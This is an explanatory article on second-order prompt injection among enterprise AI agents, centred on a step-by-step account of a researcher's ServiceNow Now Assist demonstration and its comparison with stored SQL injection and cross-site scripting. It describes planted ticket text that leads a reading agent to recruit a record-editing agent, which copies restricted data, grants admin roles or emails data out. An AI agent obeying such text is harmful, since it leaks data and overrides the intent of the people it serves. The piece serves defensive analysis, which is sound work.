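# Second-order prompt injection between enterprise AI agents

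## What a second-order injection between agents is

Second-order prompt injection is an attack on the AI agents that companies use to process tickets, sales leads, emails and other records. The attacker writes instructions into one of those records. Later, an agent with harmless duties reads the record for an employee, follows the instructions, and gets a second, more capable agent to change data, grant access or send information out of the company. The attacker never interacts with the second agent directly, and may have only a customer login or access to a public contact form.

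This is possible in current systems because language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text, and business platforms let agents pass work to one another.

### How an agent works

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions it can call to do things like read a record, update it or send an email. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, code written in advance fixes the steps, while in an agent the model chooses each step as it goes. This makes agents useful for jobs that can't be scripted in advance, but it also means an attacker can try to influence which actions the model chooses.

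*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent, and agents for office work follow much the same pattern. The program assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer.

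The risk begins when an agent appends a tool's output to its prompt. For example, an employee in accounts might ask an agent to summarize the invoices in a shared inbox. The agent calls its mail-reading tool and adds the text of each message it opens, including messages from strangers, to the same prompt as the employee's request and the developer's rules. All of that text then influences the model's next action.

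### Why the model can't reliably separate instructions from data

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to how language models work. A database engine can keep commands separate from values, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

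Developers label the parts of a prompt. In Codex, for example, every item carries a role that indicates how much weight it should have. But the labels work only if the model follows them, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that it often doesn't. They trained small classifiers on models' internal activations to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. Style outweighed the label, so text that sounded like a user's command registered as one even inside a tag that marked it as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

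A second result from Ye and colleagues is a reason not to rely on a good benchmark score. A plain injected command succeeded only 0–2% of the time on all but one of the models they tested. When they added forged reasoning in the model's own style, the rate rose to 56–70%. These were OpenAI models from 2025, and newer ones may well resist that particular trick but may still be vulnerable to others.

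*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same vector space without an enforced separation. The proof does not rule out a low failure rate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem and says it may not be achievable. Whoever secures a deployment should therefore assume that some planted text will get through, and should limit what that text can make agents do.

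### From direct injection to second-order injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types hostile instructions into the agent's own input. The attacker is the user, so properly set permissions limit the damage to what that person could already do.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads while doing a legitimate task for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate. The applicant can do this without any access to that system. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes the harm as the attacker in effect gaining the agent's privileges when the hidden text triggers a tool call that the attacker had no right to make.

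In a stored injection, the attacker's instructions sit in a record and can take effect weeks later, and more than once. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* uses the term for text in a retrieval database, where it can influence every user's answers. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* that storage is separate from delivery, since a direct or an indirect injection can either end with the session or outlast it.

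They also measured how often such an attack survives each stage, using 486 test cases and five models. On average, the agents wrote the attacker's material into lasting storage 77% of the time. Of the stored material, 86% came back into the prompt of a later session, and 65% of that changed the outcome in the attacker's favor. Overall, 42% of attacks succeeded, or about 36% where the goal was to redirect the agent's actions. These figures come from single agents, so they leave out the handover to a second one. The agent in these tests also had to save the hostile material itself, which is mostly unnecessary with company records because, for example, a ticket form saves whatever the customer types.

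A planted instruction can remain a threat after a model refuses it. *Bad Memory* (2026) found that models that declined to carry out a planted instruction sometimes left it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model could pick it up. Similarly, one agent may ignore text planted in a ticket but leave it there for the next agent to read.

From here on, "second-order injection" means a stored injection carried out through another agent. The reading agent takes in the planted text but can't follow its instructions itself, so it passes the request to a recruited agent that has the necessary tools, credentials or access. This usage follows Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni. Costello tested Now Assist, the AI agent platform of the business software company ServiceNow, and showed that text in a low-privileged user's ticket could lead a ticket-sorting agent to enlist an agent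 that edits records.

The general idea appeared earlier in *Prompt Infection* (2024), which described an injection that copies itself from a web-reading agent to a database agent, and then to an agent that can run code, which sends the data out. But an attack can work without self-copying if the injection gets the reading agent to send another agent an ordinary-looking request for help.

### Orchestrators, worker agents and the confused deputy

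Such requests usually pass through an orchestrator, which splits a task into parts and assigns each part to a worker agent. As Anthropic notes, the orchestrator derives these subtasks from the input rather than following a predefined list. That input may contain planted text. Some platforms add agent discovery, which lets agents be found and called at run time without a workflow that names them.

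*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces a case in which a user authorizes an orchestrator only to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One email, sent by a stranger, contains a payment request. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent but drops the read-only limit. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes out. The payment service correctly verified the caller but had no way to detect that the stranger's email had prompted the call.

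Computer security calls this the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate authority for a person who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident behind the term, which happened at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

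Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own license, with no way to specify which one to use for a given write. The remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users can then pass on only the access they already have.

That repair worked because the compiler was ordinary code. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", whose confusion designers can reduce but not remove. A second-order injection also involves two deputies, one after the other. The reading agent mistakes a stranger's text for part of its task. The recruited agent then receives a request from a legitimate agent and may never see the ticket that prompted it. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) identifies a key risk of multi-agent systems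 in this implicit trust, where agents accept instructions or summaries from other agents without verifying their authority.

### Four conditions

An attack of this kind needs all four of the following:

1. **A field the attacker can write.** Ticket descriptions, web-form comments and email bodies all qualify, as does any other field that holds text from someone other than the person running the agent.
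2. **An agent that reads the field.** Summarizing or categorizing is enough.
3. **A route from that agent to a more capable one.** The route may be an orchestrator, agent discovery, a fixed handover, or a shared record that the second agent picks up.
4. **An action that runs without an effective check.** AppOmni reports that its attacks succeeded only where tools ran autonomously, that is, without waiting for a person's approval.

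Removing any one of these conditions blocks the attack. The first two are often the reason the company bought the system, since a help desk has to accept text from customers and something has to read it. Most of the defensive work therefore falls on the route and the check. The fourth condition includes the word "effective" because a check can run and still test the wrong thing, as the payment service's did in the invoice example.

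The third condition does not apply if the reading agent already holds the dangerous tool. The attack is then a plain indirect injection, and separating the agents from each other does not stop it.

### Three meanings of "more privileged"

Reports on these attacks tend to describe them only as a low-privileged agent recruiting a high-privileged one. That description can mean three different things, and a fix for one may not prevent the others.

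The recruited agent may be more powerful because of a **tool gap**, meaning it has functions that the agent reading the injected text lacks, and the two can still run under the same identity. Now Assist agents run by default with the permissions of the user who started the interaction, so the extra power in AppOmni's warning about "offloading tasks from low-privileged agents to more powerful ones" comes largely from tools. The fix is to keep agents with dangerous tools out of reach of agents that read outside text.

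A second-order injection may involve an **identity gap**, where the action runs under a stronger identity than the user's, such as a service account with access to the whole personnel database. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an exact test for this kind of confused deputy attack. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of party and resource. The attack occurs when (user, resource) is not in R, (agent, resource) is in R, and the agent accesses the resource. In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salary and gets it because the agent is allowed to read the database. The usual fix is on-behalf-of authorization, in which the agent acts with permissions that a particular user has delegated to it.

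That test misses the ticket attack, though. The user is an administrator who may read every ticket, so the first part of the condition fails and the test flags nothing. The person without permission is the author of the text, who does not appear in the formula. On-behalf-of authorization therefore helps when a user with few privileges directs an agent with many, but much less when a highly privileged user's agent reads text written by a less privileged user. David C relays a rule that does cover this case: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

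The third meaning is an **access gap**. The recruited agent sits behind a gate that the attacker cannot pass, such as a chat channel open only to administrators or an interface that accepts calls only from internal agents. The recruited agent may have limited tools and a low-privilege identity. Stronger authentication at the gate achieves little, because the reading agent is an insider. The gate has to check whose text led to the request.

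An incident can involve more than one gap, and the Now Assist demonstration had all three: different tools, an administrator's identity, and a channel that only the administrator could use. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) instead sorts the threats by what goes wrong with an agent's authority. An agent may misuse authority it properly holds, injected text may lead it to acquire or use permissions beyond its task, or a worker agent may have had too much authority from the start. This scheme helps in deciding which permissions to cut, but it doesn't show which barrier the attacker got around.

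### Other uses of the term

"Second-order prompt injection" has no settled meaning. The website security firm SiteGuarding applies it to any indirect injection planted in stored data, with or without a second agent.

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *CommandSans*, use "second-order injection" to mean an attack on the filter that protects an agent. Their filter removes instructions aimed at AI systems from a tool's output before the agent receives it. If the filter is a capable language model, an attacker can tell it to skip a marked passage and put the instruction meant for the agent inside that passage. They made this attack work with GPT-4 as the filter, and they built their own filter from a much smaller model that can label text but can't follow instructions. A product advertised as protecting against second-order injection in this sense may do nothing to limit the requests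 one agent can send another.

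## The ServiceNow Now Assist demonstration, step by step

AppOmni published Aaron Costello's attack on Now Assist on November 19, 2025. Companies use the ServiceNow platform to handle IT tickets, staff requests and customer cases. AppOmni says 8,400 organizations use the platform, including 85% of the Fortune 500, so a risky default affects many help desks.

Costello's attack relied on settings that a customer can change, not on a software bug, and ServiceNow confirmed that the agents had behaved as intended. A defender therefore can't rely on a patch and has to understand the configuration well enough to judge it.

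### Three defaults that let agents find each other

AppOmni traces agent discovery in Now Assist to three settings, all of them on by default when Costello did the research.

The underlying language model has to support agent discovery. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model, Now LLM, and OpenAI's models hosted on Microsoft Azure, and both supported it. The agents also have to belong to the same team. The platform automatically groups agents into a team when an administrator deploys them to the same chat channel, such as the standard Virtual Agent chatbot or the Now Assist Developer panel. Finally, each agent has to be marked as discoverable, which the platform does when someone publishes it.

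The team is the easiest of these to create by accident. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* explains how to put an agent on the chatbot. The administrator opens the agent's availability tab, turns on the display for Virtual Agent, and selects the assistants where the agent should be discoverable and the user roles that may access it. These choices all concern which people can talk to the agent. Even the "Discoverable" switch, as described there, makes the platform invoke an agent that matches what a user has typed. An administrator might follow these steps for a ticket summarizer in March and a record editor in June. The two agents are then on the same team, although nobody decided that one should be able to call the other.

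Developers who build agents in code can end up in the same position. ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* states that a new agent goes to both the Now Assist panel and Virtual Agent by default. Agents from unrelated projects can therefore easily share a channel.

### What the ReAct Engine and the Orchestrator do

Two background components handle the calls between agents, and AppOmni notes that most users, and even platform administrators, don't know they exist. The AiA ReAct Engine passes information between agents and delegates tasks to them. (ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is a common design in which a model alternates between working out the next step and taking it.) When the engine needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator looks for the most suitable one. It searches only the discoverable agents in the team that belongs to the channel where the conversation began.

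ServiceNow uses "Orchestrator" more broadly, to mean the whole job of coordinating agents. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* describes agents that work in repeated steps and request help from the Orchestrator when they run into difficulty. The attack depends on this behavior. A Now Assist agent that has no function for changing records has a built-in way to find another agent that does, whereas in most software a program without that function can't change them.

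In a later post, AppOmni published Costello's partial reconstruction of the code that runs an agent. The platform opens an execution plan and puts the calling user's details and messages into short-term memory. A planning step turns the objective into subtasks. The Orchestrator then queues the subtasks and runs agents to complete them. Although the platform records who is calling, the reconstruction shows no step that records who wrote the text that led to a subtask. The reconstruction may be missing steps, because Costello could not open some of the scripts and had to infer what they did from the surrounding code.

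### The two tickets

AppOmni's main example uses a chat channel that only an administrator could use. Costello deployed several agents to it, including two of ServiceNow's prebuilt agents. The Categorize ITSM incident AI agent (ITSM stands for IT service management) could read and summarize incident tickets. The Record Management AI agent could read, create and update incident tickets and any other record in a table derived from the platform's general task table.

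Costello also created an attacker account that could open tickets but not read other users' tickets. An access control list (ACL) enforced that limit. An ACL is a rule that defines which users or roles may read, change or invoke something.

The first ticket, INC0000001, contained text that the attacker's account did not have permission to read. The second, INC0000002, belonged to the attacker, who had put the planted text in its description field. The administrator had access to both.

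The planted text essentially said that any agent reading INC0000002 could finish its task only after fetching the description of INC0000001 and writing it into the description of INC0000002. Costello added that an agent unable to do this itself could look for others that could.

The attack then ran as follows:

1. The administrator has the categorizing agent process INC0000002, which is an everyday request.
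2. The agent reads the description field, and the planted text enters its prompt alongside the administrator's request.
3. The model accepts the detour as part of the job. The agent has no tool for updating a ticket, so it needs help.
4. The ReAct Engine looks for an agent to take on the task. The Orchestrator searches the channel's team and finds the Record Management agent.
5. The Record Management agent writes the text of INC0000001 into INC0000002. (Either agent could have read INC0000001, but only this one could make the change.) The platform allows both the read and the write, because the session belongs to an administrator.
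6. The attacker opens INC0000002 and reads the restricted text.

The ACL on INC0000001 worked correctly throughout. It denied the attacker access and granted it to the administrator, whose own session then moved the record's text to a place where the attacker could read it.

The attacker also needed to know very little. The planted text did not name the Record Management agent, because the Orchestrator would find whatever suitable agent was available. It named the target ticket, but ticket numbers are easy to guess when they are sequential.

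In this version, nothing left the company's systems. The attacker read the stolen text on the ordinary ticket page, so a filter on outgoing email or web traffic would not have caught the theft. The administrator might not have noticed it, since the planted text let the agent complete its original task after copying the stolen text. The stolen text went into the same field as the planted text, so a plain update would have overwritten the attacker's instructions, and an investigator might need the field's change history to find them.

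### Both agents had the administrator's permissions

TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes the recruited agent as having higher privileges. Its example uses a "Workflow Triage Agent" and a "Data Retrieval Agent", neither of which appears in AppOmni's post.

In Costello's example, both agents had the permissions of the administrator who started the interaction. ServiceNow confirms that this is the default, stating that a workflow started in the Now Assist panel executes its tools as the logged-in user. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* adds that an agent inherits all of that user's roles unless the customer turns on role masking, which limits the agent to an approved subset.

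The categorizing agent was already running with an administrator's right to change INC0000002. It lacked only a tool to do so, which the Record Management agent supplied.

An auditor should therefore list the tools available to every agent in a team and compare them with the access of the most privileged person who uses the channel, because that access limits the damage. If a technician who could not read INC0000001 had made the same request, the ACL should have stopped the copy. A search for agents that run under powerful service accounts would have found nothing wrong with this deployment.

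Restricting who may invoke the Record Management agent would not have helped much. ServiceNow's *Combined Now Assist AI agents release notes* describe ACLs that determine who may discover and trigger an agent. But the request in Costello's example came from an administrator's session, so it would have passed even a rule admitting only administrators.

The press description does fit some deployments. ServiceNow's guide explains that a developer can set an agent to always run as one fixed user, no matter who invokes it. If that user has wider access than the person in the conversation, an attacker who recruits the agent gains permissions as well as tools. An auditor should check for this setting separately.

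### Role assignment and outbound email

Costello got more damaging results with other planted texts. In one variant described by AppOmni, an agent gave a malicious user several roles, including admin. In another, on an instance with outgoing mail enabled, agents sent information out by email.

The role assignment is the most serious of these results because an attacker with the admin role can log in and take whatever they like without going through an agent again. The ticket copy gives the attacker one piece of text and depends on an administrator processing the right ticket. The email variant does not require the attacker to be able to open a ticket afterwards, so it could suit a stranger who can only submit a web form.

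AppOmni does not identify the agent that assigned the roles. It describes the Record Management agent as limited to tables derived from the task table, so that agent should not be able to assign roles, which ServiceNow stores elsewhere. According to the later AppOmni post, however, the agent's tool for creating records worked on arbitrary tables, and Costello used it to write to the table that assigns roles to users. The same tool may also explain the earlier result. Either way, the mismatch is a good reason to check which tables a tool can write to rather than rely on a summary of what its agent is for.

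### Prompt injection protection was on

AppOmni reports that the attack worked even though ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout the tests, so turning the feature on doesn't make a deployment safe.

AppOmni reports that prompt injection protection was enabled, but not what it was set to do on detecting an attempt or whether it detected the planted text. The demonstration therefore isn't enough to show that the feature is useless. ServiceNow's *AI Agent Studio overview* lists the "prompt injection attempt decision" among the settings an administrator can configure in AI Guardian, the product's current safety layer. A filter that missed the text would need a different fix from one that detected it but let the agent continue.

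The planted text would also have been hard for a filter to catch. It was a request to put one ticket's description into another, which a help-desk worker might legitimately make. The request was hostile because of who had written it and who could read the result, and a filter couldn't determine either from the wording.

### The override property is off by default

The attacks that AppOmni describes needed autonomous tools. The alternative is supervised mode, in which a tool waits for a person's approval. Administrators choose between the two for each tool, but one system property can override their choices:

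`sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override`

When this property is true, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all of its tools autonomously, including those an administrator set to supervised. A single harmless lookup tool set to run autonomously would therefore remove the approval step from the agent's most dangerous tool.

AppOmni says the property is set to false by default, and ServiceNow's reference for the later Australia release lists the same default. The Hacker News (2025) included disabling the property in its list of mitigations, and TechRadar repeated the advice, which gives the impression that ServiceNow ships the product with the override on. If nobody has changed the property on an instance, following this advice alone won't make the instance any safer.

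The check is still worth making, because someone may have turned the override on to stop approval prompts from interrupting a workflow. AppOmni says the override affects any agent with an autonomous tool, while ServiceNow says it makes agentic workflows run fully autonomously. An auditor who finds it set to true should assume it does both.

If the property was at its default in Costello's tests, then the tools that did the damage must have been set to autonomous individually. AppOmni doesn't say whether ServiceNow supplied them that way or Costello changed them. The discovery settings were defaults, but putting a ticket reader and a record editor on the same administrator channel was a choice, and the tools' execution mode may have been another. The tests therefore don't fully support TechRadar's statement that the attack works when a customer leaves Now Assist in its default setup. A customer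 who has never changed a setting may be exposed, and can find out only by checking each tool's execution mode.

### ServiceNow's answer

Costello reported the behavior to ServiceNow before publishing. ServiceNow confirmed that the behavior was intended and updated its documentation, which now describes the risks of these settings more clearly, according to The Hacker News. TechRadar, citing that report, adds that ServiceNow would not make any changes, but The Hacker News mentions only the documentation update.

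The answer is a reasonable defense of agent discovery, since customers want agents that can get help from other agents, the feature worked as ServiceNow intended, and supervised mode was available for dangerous tools. It is less convincing about the default settings. Costello told The Hacker News that the settings are "easy to overlook", and the setup steps support this, since none of them involves choosing which agents should be able to call which others.

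Companies usually learn about weaknesses in their software from security advisories and lists of missing patches. ServiceNow does not regard this behavior as a flaw, so there is no fixed version to install, and a fully updated instance can still be open to the attack. By contrast, a separate flaw that Costello reported in October 2025, which AppOmni calls BodySnatcher, was fixed within a week and received an entry in the public vulnerability database.

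ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent*, updated in September 2026, recommends supervised mode for sensitive or critical actions on the grounds that an agent might not execute as expected. It still does not mention that a request may have started with a stranger's text and arrived through another agent. An administrator could conclude that a well-tested record editor always executes as expected and leave its tools in autonomous mode.

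### How strong the evidence is

The demonstration comes from one researcher, who controlled the accounts, the agents and the tickets. AppOmni doesn't report how many versions of the planted text Costello tried, how often the final version worked, or which version of the model was running. The result shows that the attack was possible on Now Assist in 2025, but not whether it would have worked nearly every time or one time in fifty. Even a low success rate would matter to a defender, because an attacker can easily file many tickets.

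AppOmni announced AgentGuard, a product that monitors Now Assist agents, on the same day as the research, and Costello's post recommends it repeatedly. This commercial interest is a reason to be skeptical of the broader warnings, such as Costello's statement to The Hacker News that organizations not closely examining their configurations are "likely already at risk". It is less of a reason to doubt the account of the settings, which any customer can check. ServiceNow also confirmed the mechanism, though it had a strong incentive to dispute it if it was wrong.

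Outside testing would help, but the 2025 AI Agent Index, a catalog of deployed agents hosted at MIT, found none for ServiceNow's agents. The index lists AppOmni's finding as research into a risk, not an incident.

### What has changed since

ServiceNow has renamed Now Assist to ServiceNow Otto, so current documentation refers to "ServiceNow Otto AI agents" and the "ServiceNow Otto panel". The system properties still have their old names.

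ServiceNow has also removed the Record Management agent. According to AppOmni, it did so after Costello reported BodySnatcher, in which the same agent created an administrator account. The agent was powerful and came with every installation, but removing it leaves the route between agents open. ServiceNow gives developers standard tools for creating, looking up, updating and deleting records, and a custom agent with an update tool could play the same part. The Categorize ITSM incident agent, which did the reading in the example, is still in the product, as ServiceNow's 2026 release notes list fixes to it.

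Removing an agent from a channel may not stop it from running. While investigating BodySnatcher, Costello found that the platform could run any active agent for a user with the necessary permissions, even if no administrator had deployed that agent to a channel. Deactivating unused agents is safer.

The models have changed too. ServiceNow said in an FAQ from around December 2025 that its orchestration layer used GPT-4.1 by default. It has since added GPT-5.4 to the defaults and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to the options, according to its *Now Assist AI agents release notes*. Newer models may well refuse to follow the instructions in Costello's planted text more often. But the attack doesn't depend on a particular model, and customers should test the one they run.

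Some newer-looking safeguards address runaway agents rather than prompt injection. ServiceNow's reference lists a "kill switch" that by default only issues a warning, and only after agents have fired repeatedly on at least 25 different records. A related check aborts an execution that keeps updating the same record, with a limit of five matching executions in 15 minutes. Both are useful against loops, but the ticket attack needed only one update to one record.

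It is less clear whether the three discovery defaults still apply. The Zurich release was current when AppOmni published, and the Australia and Brazil releases followed in 2026. In its public documentation for these later releases, ServiceNow neither repeats the defaults that Costello described nor says it has withdrawn them.

| Setting | Default reported by AppOmni in 2025 | ServiceNow's documentation for 2026 | What to check |
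|---|---|---|---|
| Model supports discovery | Yes, for both available models | More models available. Virtual Agent can still route conversations to agents by default | The models in use, and the property `sn_nowassist_va.router_redirect_va_agentic` |
| Agents share a team | Automatic for agents on the same channel | Teams still exist, but no default for grouping appears | The Team members table, `sn_aia_team_member` |
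| Agents are discoverable | Yes, on publication | No default appears for discovery within a team | The Discoverable setting of each published agent |

Two details in ServiceNow's documentation do not amount to a fix, though they could be mistaken for one. *Deprecation information for all Yokohama features and products* records that a patch to the older Yokohama release removed `sn_aia.use_agents_in_planner`, a property that configured agent discovery. ServiceNow does not say there what replaced it, and removing the property does not necessarily turn discovery off. *Microsoft Teams team management AI agent*, from August 2026, describes a ready-made agent that third-party agents, meaning those from outside the platform, cannot access by default. That setting does not block a ticket reader on the same ServiceNow instance. More encouragingly, the agent comes with no channel defined, so an administrator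 has to deploy it before it can join a team in the way Costello described.

Setting the routing property to `NEVER` would stop Virtual Agent from using agents at all, which is more than most customers want. Until ServiceNow publishes the defaults, it is sensible to assume that agents on the same channel can find each other. A customer can test this on a non-production instance by giving a reading agent a task it lacks the tool to finish, then checking the execution log to see which other agent ran.

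## What stored SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting teach

Since at least 2002, security researchers have described text that does nothing when a system saves it to a company's own records but causes harm when another part of the system uses it. The best-known forms are second-order SQL injection, which targets databases, and stored cross-site scripting, which targets browsers. Both resemble the attack on Now Assist closely enough to help a defender, but the remedies that brought them under control don't work on a language model.

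In this older usage, "second-order" means only that a system stores the attacker's text and acts on it later. The attack on agents also requires a second, more capable program.

### A username that changes someone else's password

SQL is the language that most business software uses to query databases. In ordinary SQL injection, an application pastes a user's input into a query, and the database reads part of that input as a command.

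A common early defense was escaping, which means altering special characters so that the database treats them as plain text. In Microsoft's dialect of SQL, a single quotation mark ends a text value, so applications doubled any that a user typed, and the database read each pair as one ordinary character.

Anley (2002), in *Advanced SQL Injection In SQL Server Applications*, showed how an attacker could get around this on a website where anyone can register:

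1. The attacker registers a username consisting of the word "admin", a quotation mark and two hyphens. The hyphens turn the rest of a line into a comment.
2. The registration code doubles the quotation mark. The database saves the name as the attacker typed it, and nothing else happens.
3. The attacker logs in and asks to change the password on this new account. The code escapes what arrives from the form and confirms the old password.
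4. To save the new password, the code builds another query. It takes the username from the database this time, and doesn't escape it. The quotation mark ends the name after "admin", and the hyphens cancel whatever follows.
5. The database changes the password of the real administrator's account to one the attacker chose.

The escaping at registration was correct, but it protected only the query that saved the name. The developer trusted the name when reusing it because it came from the company's own database, but the database returned exactly what the attacker had typed.

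Anley advised checking all data that goes into a query, including data already in the system. An attacker may not need the website, because text can also enter through an email interface or an error log. A help desk that turns incoming email into tickets also lets an attacker submit text by email.

The more lasting fix is the parameterized query. The developer sends the database the structure of the query with placeholders for the values, which are sent separately. The structure is fixed before any value arrives, so a quotation mark in a username can't change it. In Anley's example, the password query needs to be parameterized, because parameterizing only the registration query wouldn't stop the attack.

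### A script that runs in a colleague's browser

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to include a script in one of its pages, and a visitor's browser runs the script as if the site's owner had written it. In the stored form, the attacker saves the script in a profile, comment or ticket, and it runs for whoever opens that page later. The script runs with that person's login session, so it can do whatever the site allows that person to do. Kieżun, Guo and colleagues call the stored form the most serious kind of cross-site scripting.

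TechnicalInfo's *Second-order Code Injection*, which Ollmann (2004) announced to the Bugtraq security mailing list in *New Whitepaper*, covers the wider pattern in detail. In its help desk example, a customer puts a script in a field of their own account record. The developers have done little to check that field, because only the customer can see it on the public site. But support staff view customer records through an internal web application, and the script runs in the browser of the first employee who opens the record. An attacker who doesn't want to wait can phone the support line and ask someone to look at the account.

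Replies on the mailing list suggested that this was a practical problem. Nicolas Gregoire (2004) described audits of large companies where anyone with a valid email address could submit data through the public website. Staff then processed the data on the internal network, where company policy required their browsers to fully trust internal pages. Crispin Cowan (2004) recalled a 1998 case outside the web, in which an attacker could plant code in the database behind a file-search command. The code ran when root, the user with full system privileges, did a search.

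The main fix for stored cross-site scripting is output encoding. When the site builds a page, it replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes that display the same characters. The browser then shows the attacker's script as text instead of running it. Like the parameterized query, output encoding is applied at the point where the system uses the data.

### How the attacks correspond

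| | Second-order SQL injection | Stored cross-site scripting | Second-order prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the input sits** | A database field, such as a username | A profile, comment, log entry or ticket | A ticket, lead, email or other record |
| **What later interprets it** | The database engine, through a query built from stored text | The browser of someone who views the page | The reading agent's model, and then the recruited agent's |
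| **Whose authority it gains** | The application's database account | The viewer's login session | The permissions of the employee or service account behind the agents, and the recruited agent's tools |
| **Why checks at entry miss it** | Escaping protects the query that saves the value, not a later one | The field looks harmless on the site that collects it | The text is an ordinary sentence, and the harm depends on who reads it and with what tools |

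The ticket attack resembles stored cross-site scripting more than SQL injection. In both the ticket attack and cross-site scripting, someone with more access than a record's author opens the record, and the author's instructions run in their session without their knowledge, so the permission checks pass.

The last row of the table implies that deploying an agent can make old data unsafe. Ollmann warned that data marked safe for one application may not be safe for another, and an agent is a new application. A company may have years of tickets collected when only people read them. Nobody checked that text for its effect on a language model, and all of it becomes possible input when the company deploys a ticket-summarizing agent.

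The older flaws also persisted long after the fix was known, because developers couldn't easily see which stored values reached which queries and pages. In *Static Detection of Second-Order Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (2014), Dahse and Holz present what they call the first automated tool for finding these flaws in source code. The tool records where an application writes outside input to a database or session and where it reads the same location back. It reports a flaw if the value then reaches a sensitive operation without being cleaned. Twelve years after Anley's paper, the tool found 159 flaws in six popular web applications. It also found critical flaws in applications that earlier studies had analyzed.

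### Why a language model has no equivalent fix

Parameterized queries and output encoding both depend on a formal grammar. A database engine parses a query by fixed rules, so a developer can settle which parts are commands before a value arrives. HTML also has fixed rules, so a developer can work out which characters to encode in each part of a page. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that natural language has no such grammar, and that models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear.

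Escaping therefore doesn't stop an injected instruction written in ordinary English. Some developers build prompts with Handlebars, a web template engine that Microsoft's Semantic Kernel framework supports for prompts. By default, Handlebars encodes HTML characters in the values it inserts. That would stop a script from running on a web page, but an English request to copy one ticket into another contains no special characters, so it reaches the model unchanged. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes the boundary between instruction and data in such prompts as purely textual.

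A more basic difference is that an agent's data is supposed to influence what the agent does. A database can store a username without acting on its meaning, but a ticket agent has to act on what a ticket means, since reports of a security breach and a broken printer should go to different teams. Even a perfect label marking the ticket as outside text would not determine which effects that text may have.

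*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* uses a security property that requires only that a model make the same control decisions, such as whether to call a tool, for inputs with the same meaning. Disguising a request with odd characters or an encoding should make no difference. The paper's impossibility proof, mentioned earlier, shows that current designs can't guarantee even this. A model with this property could still obey a plainly worded request from a stranger, as long as it also obeyed every rewording of that request.

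The defenses also fail differently. A correctly parameterized query blocks the thousandth attempt as reliably as the first, but a model resists each attempt only with some probability, so an attacker who can file many tickets has a better chance of succeeding. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models may well do better, but an attack that rarely works on a single attempt can still be likely to work over many.

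### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument, and the replies

These differences led the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to warn against the comparison. In the December 2025 post, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because many security professionals who know web applications assume prompt injection is conceptually similar to SQL injection. They may then expect a fix that eliminates the problem, but training a model to favor its instructions, marking text as data and detecting attacks can only reduce it.

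David C sees some value in these measures, since marking outside text can make an attack harder. David C is most skeptical of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Anley made a similar objection to blocklists in 2002, and added that later processing can undo the filtering. If one step searches for forbidden words and the next strips out quotation marks, an attacker can put quotation marks inside the forbidden words so that the first step misses them and the second restores them. An agent creates the same kind of weakness when it decodes, translates or summarizes a ticket that a filter has already checked.

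According to the post, researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and the attack peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites. Better defaults came only after a decade of data leaks. David C fears that companies will repeat this by building generative AI into most applications before designing for prompt injection.

The replies mostly accept the point about fixes but defend the comparison for other purposes. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) calls the comparison a poor guide to mitigation but a useful way to describe attacks. Analysts can break an injection into parts, such as the harmless-looking document that carries it and the channel that returns the results, as exploit developers do with older attacks. McHugh works for Preamble, which sells AI security and says it discovered prompt injection in 2022, but the argument for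 a shared vocabulary doesn't depend on that affiliation.

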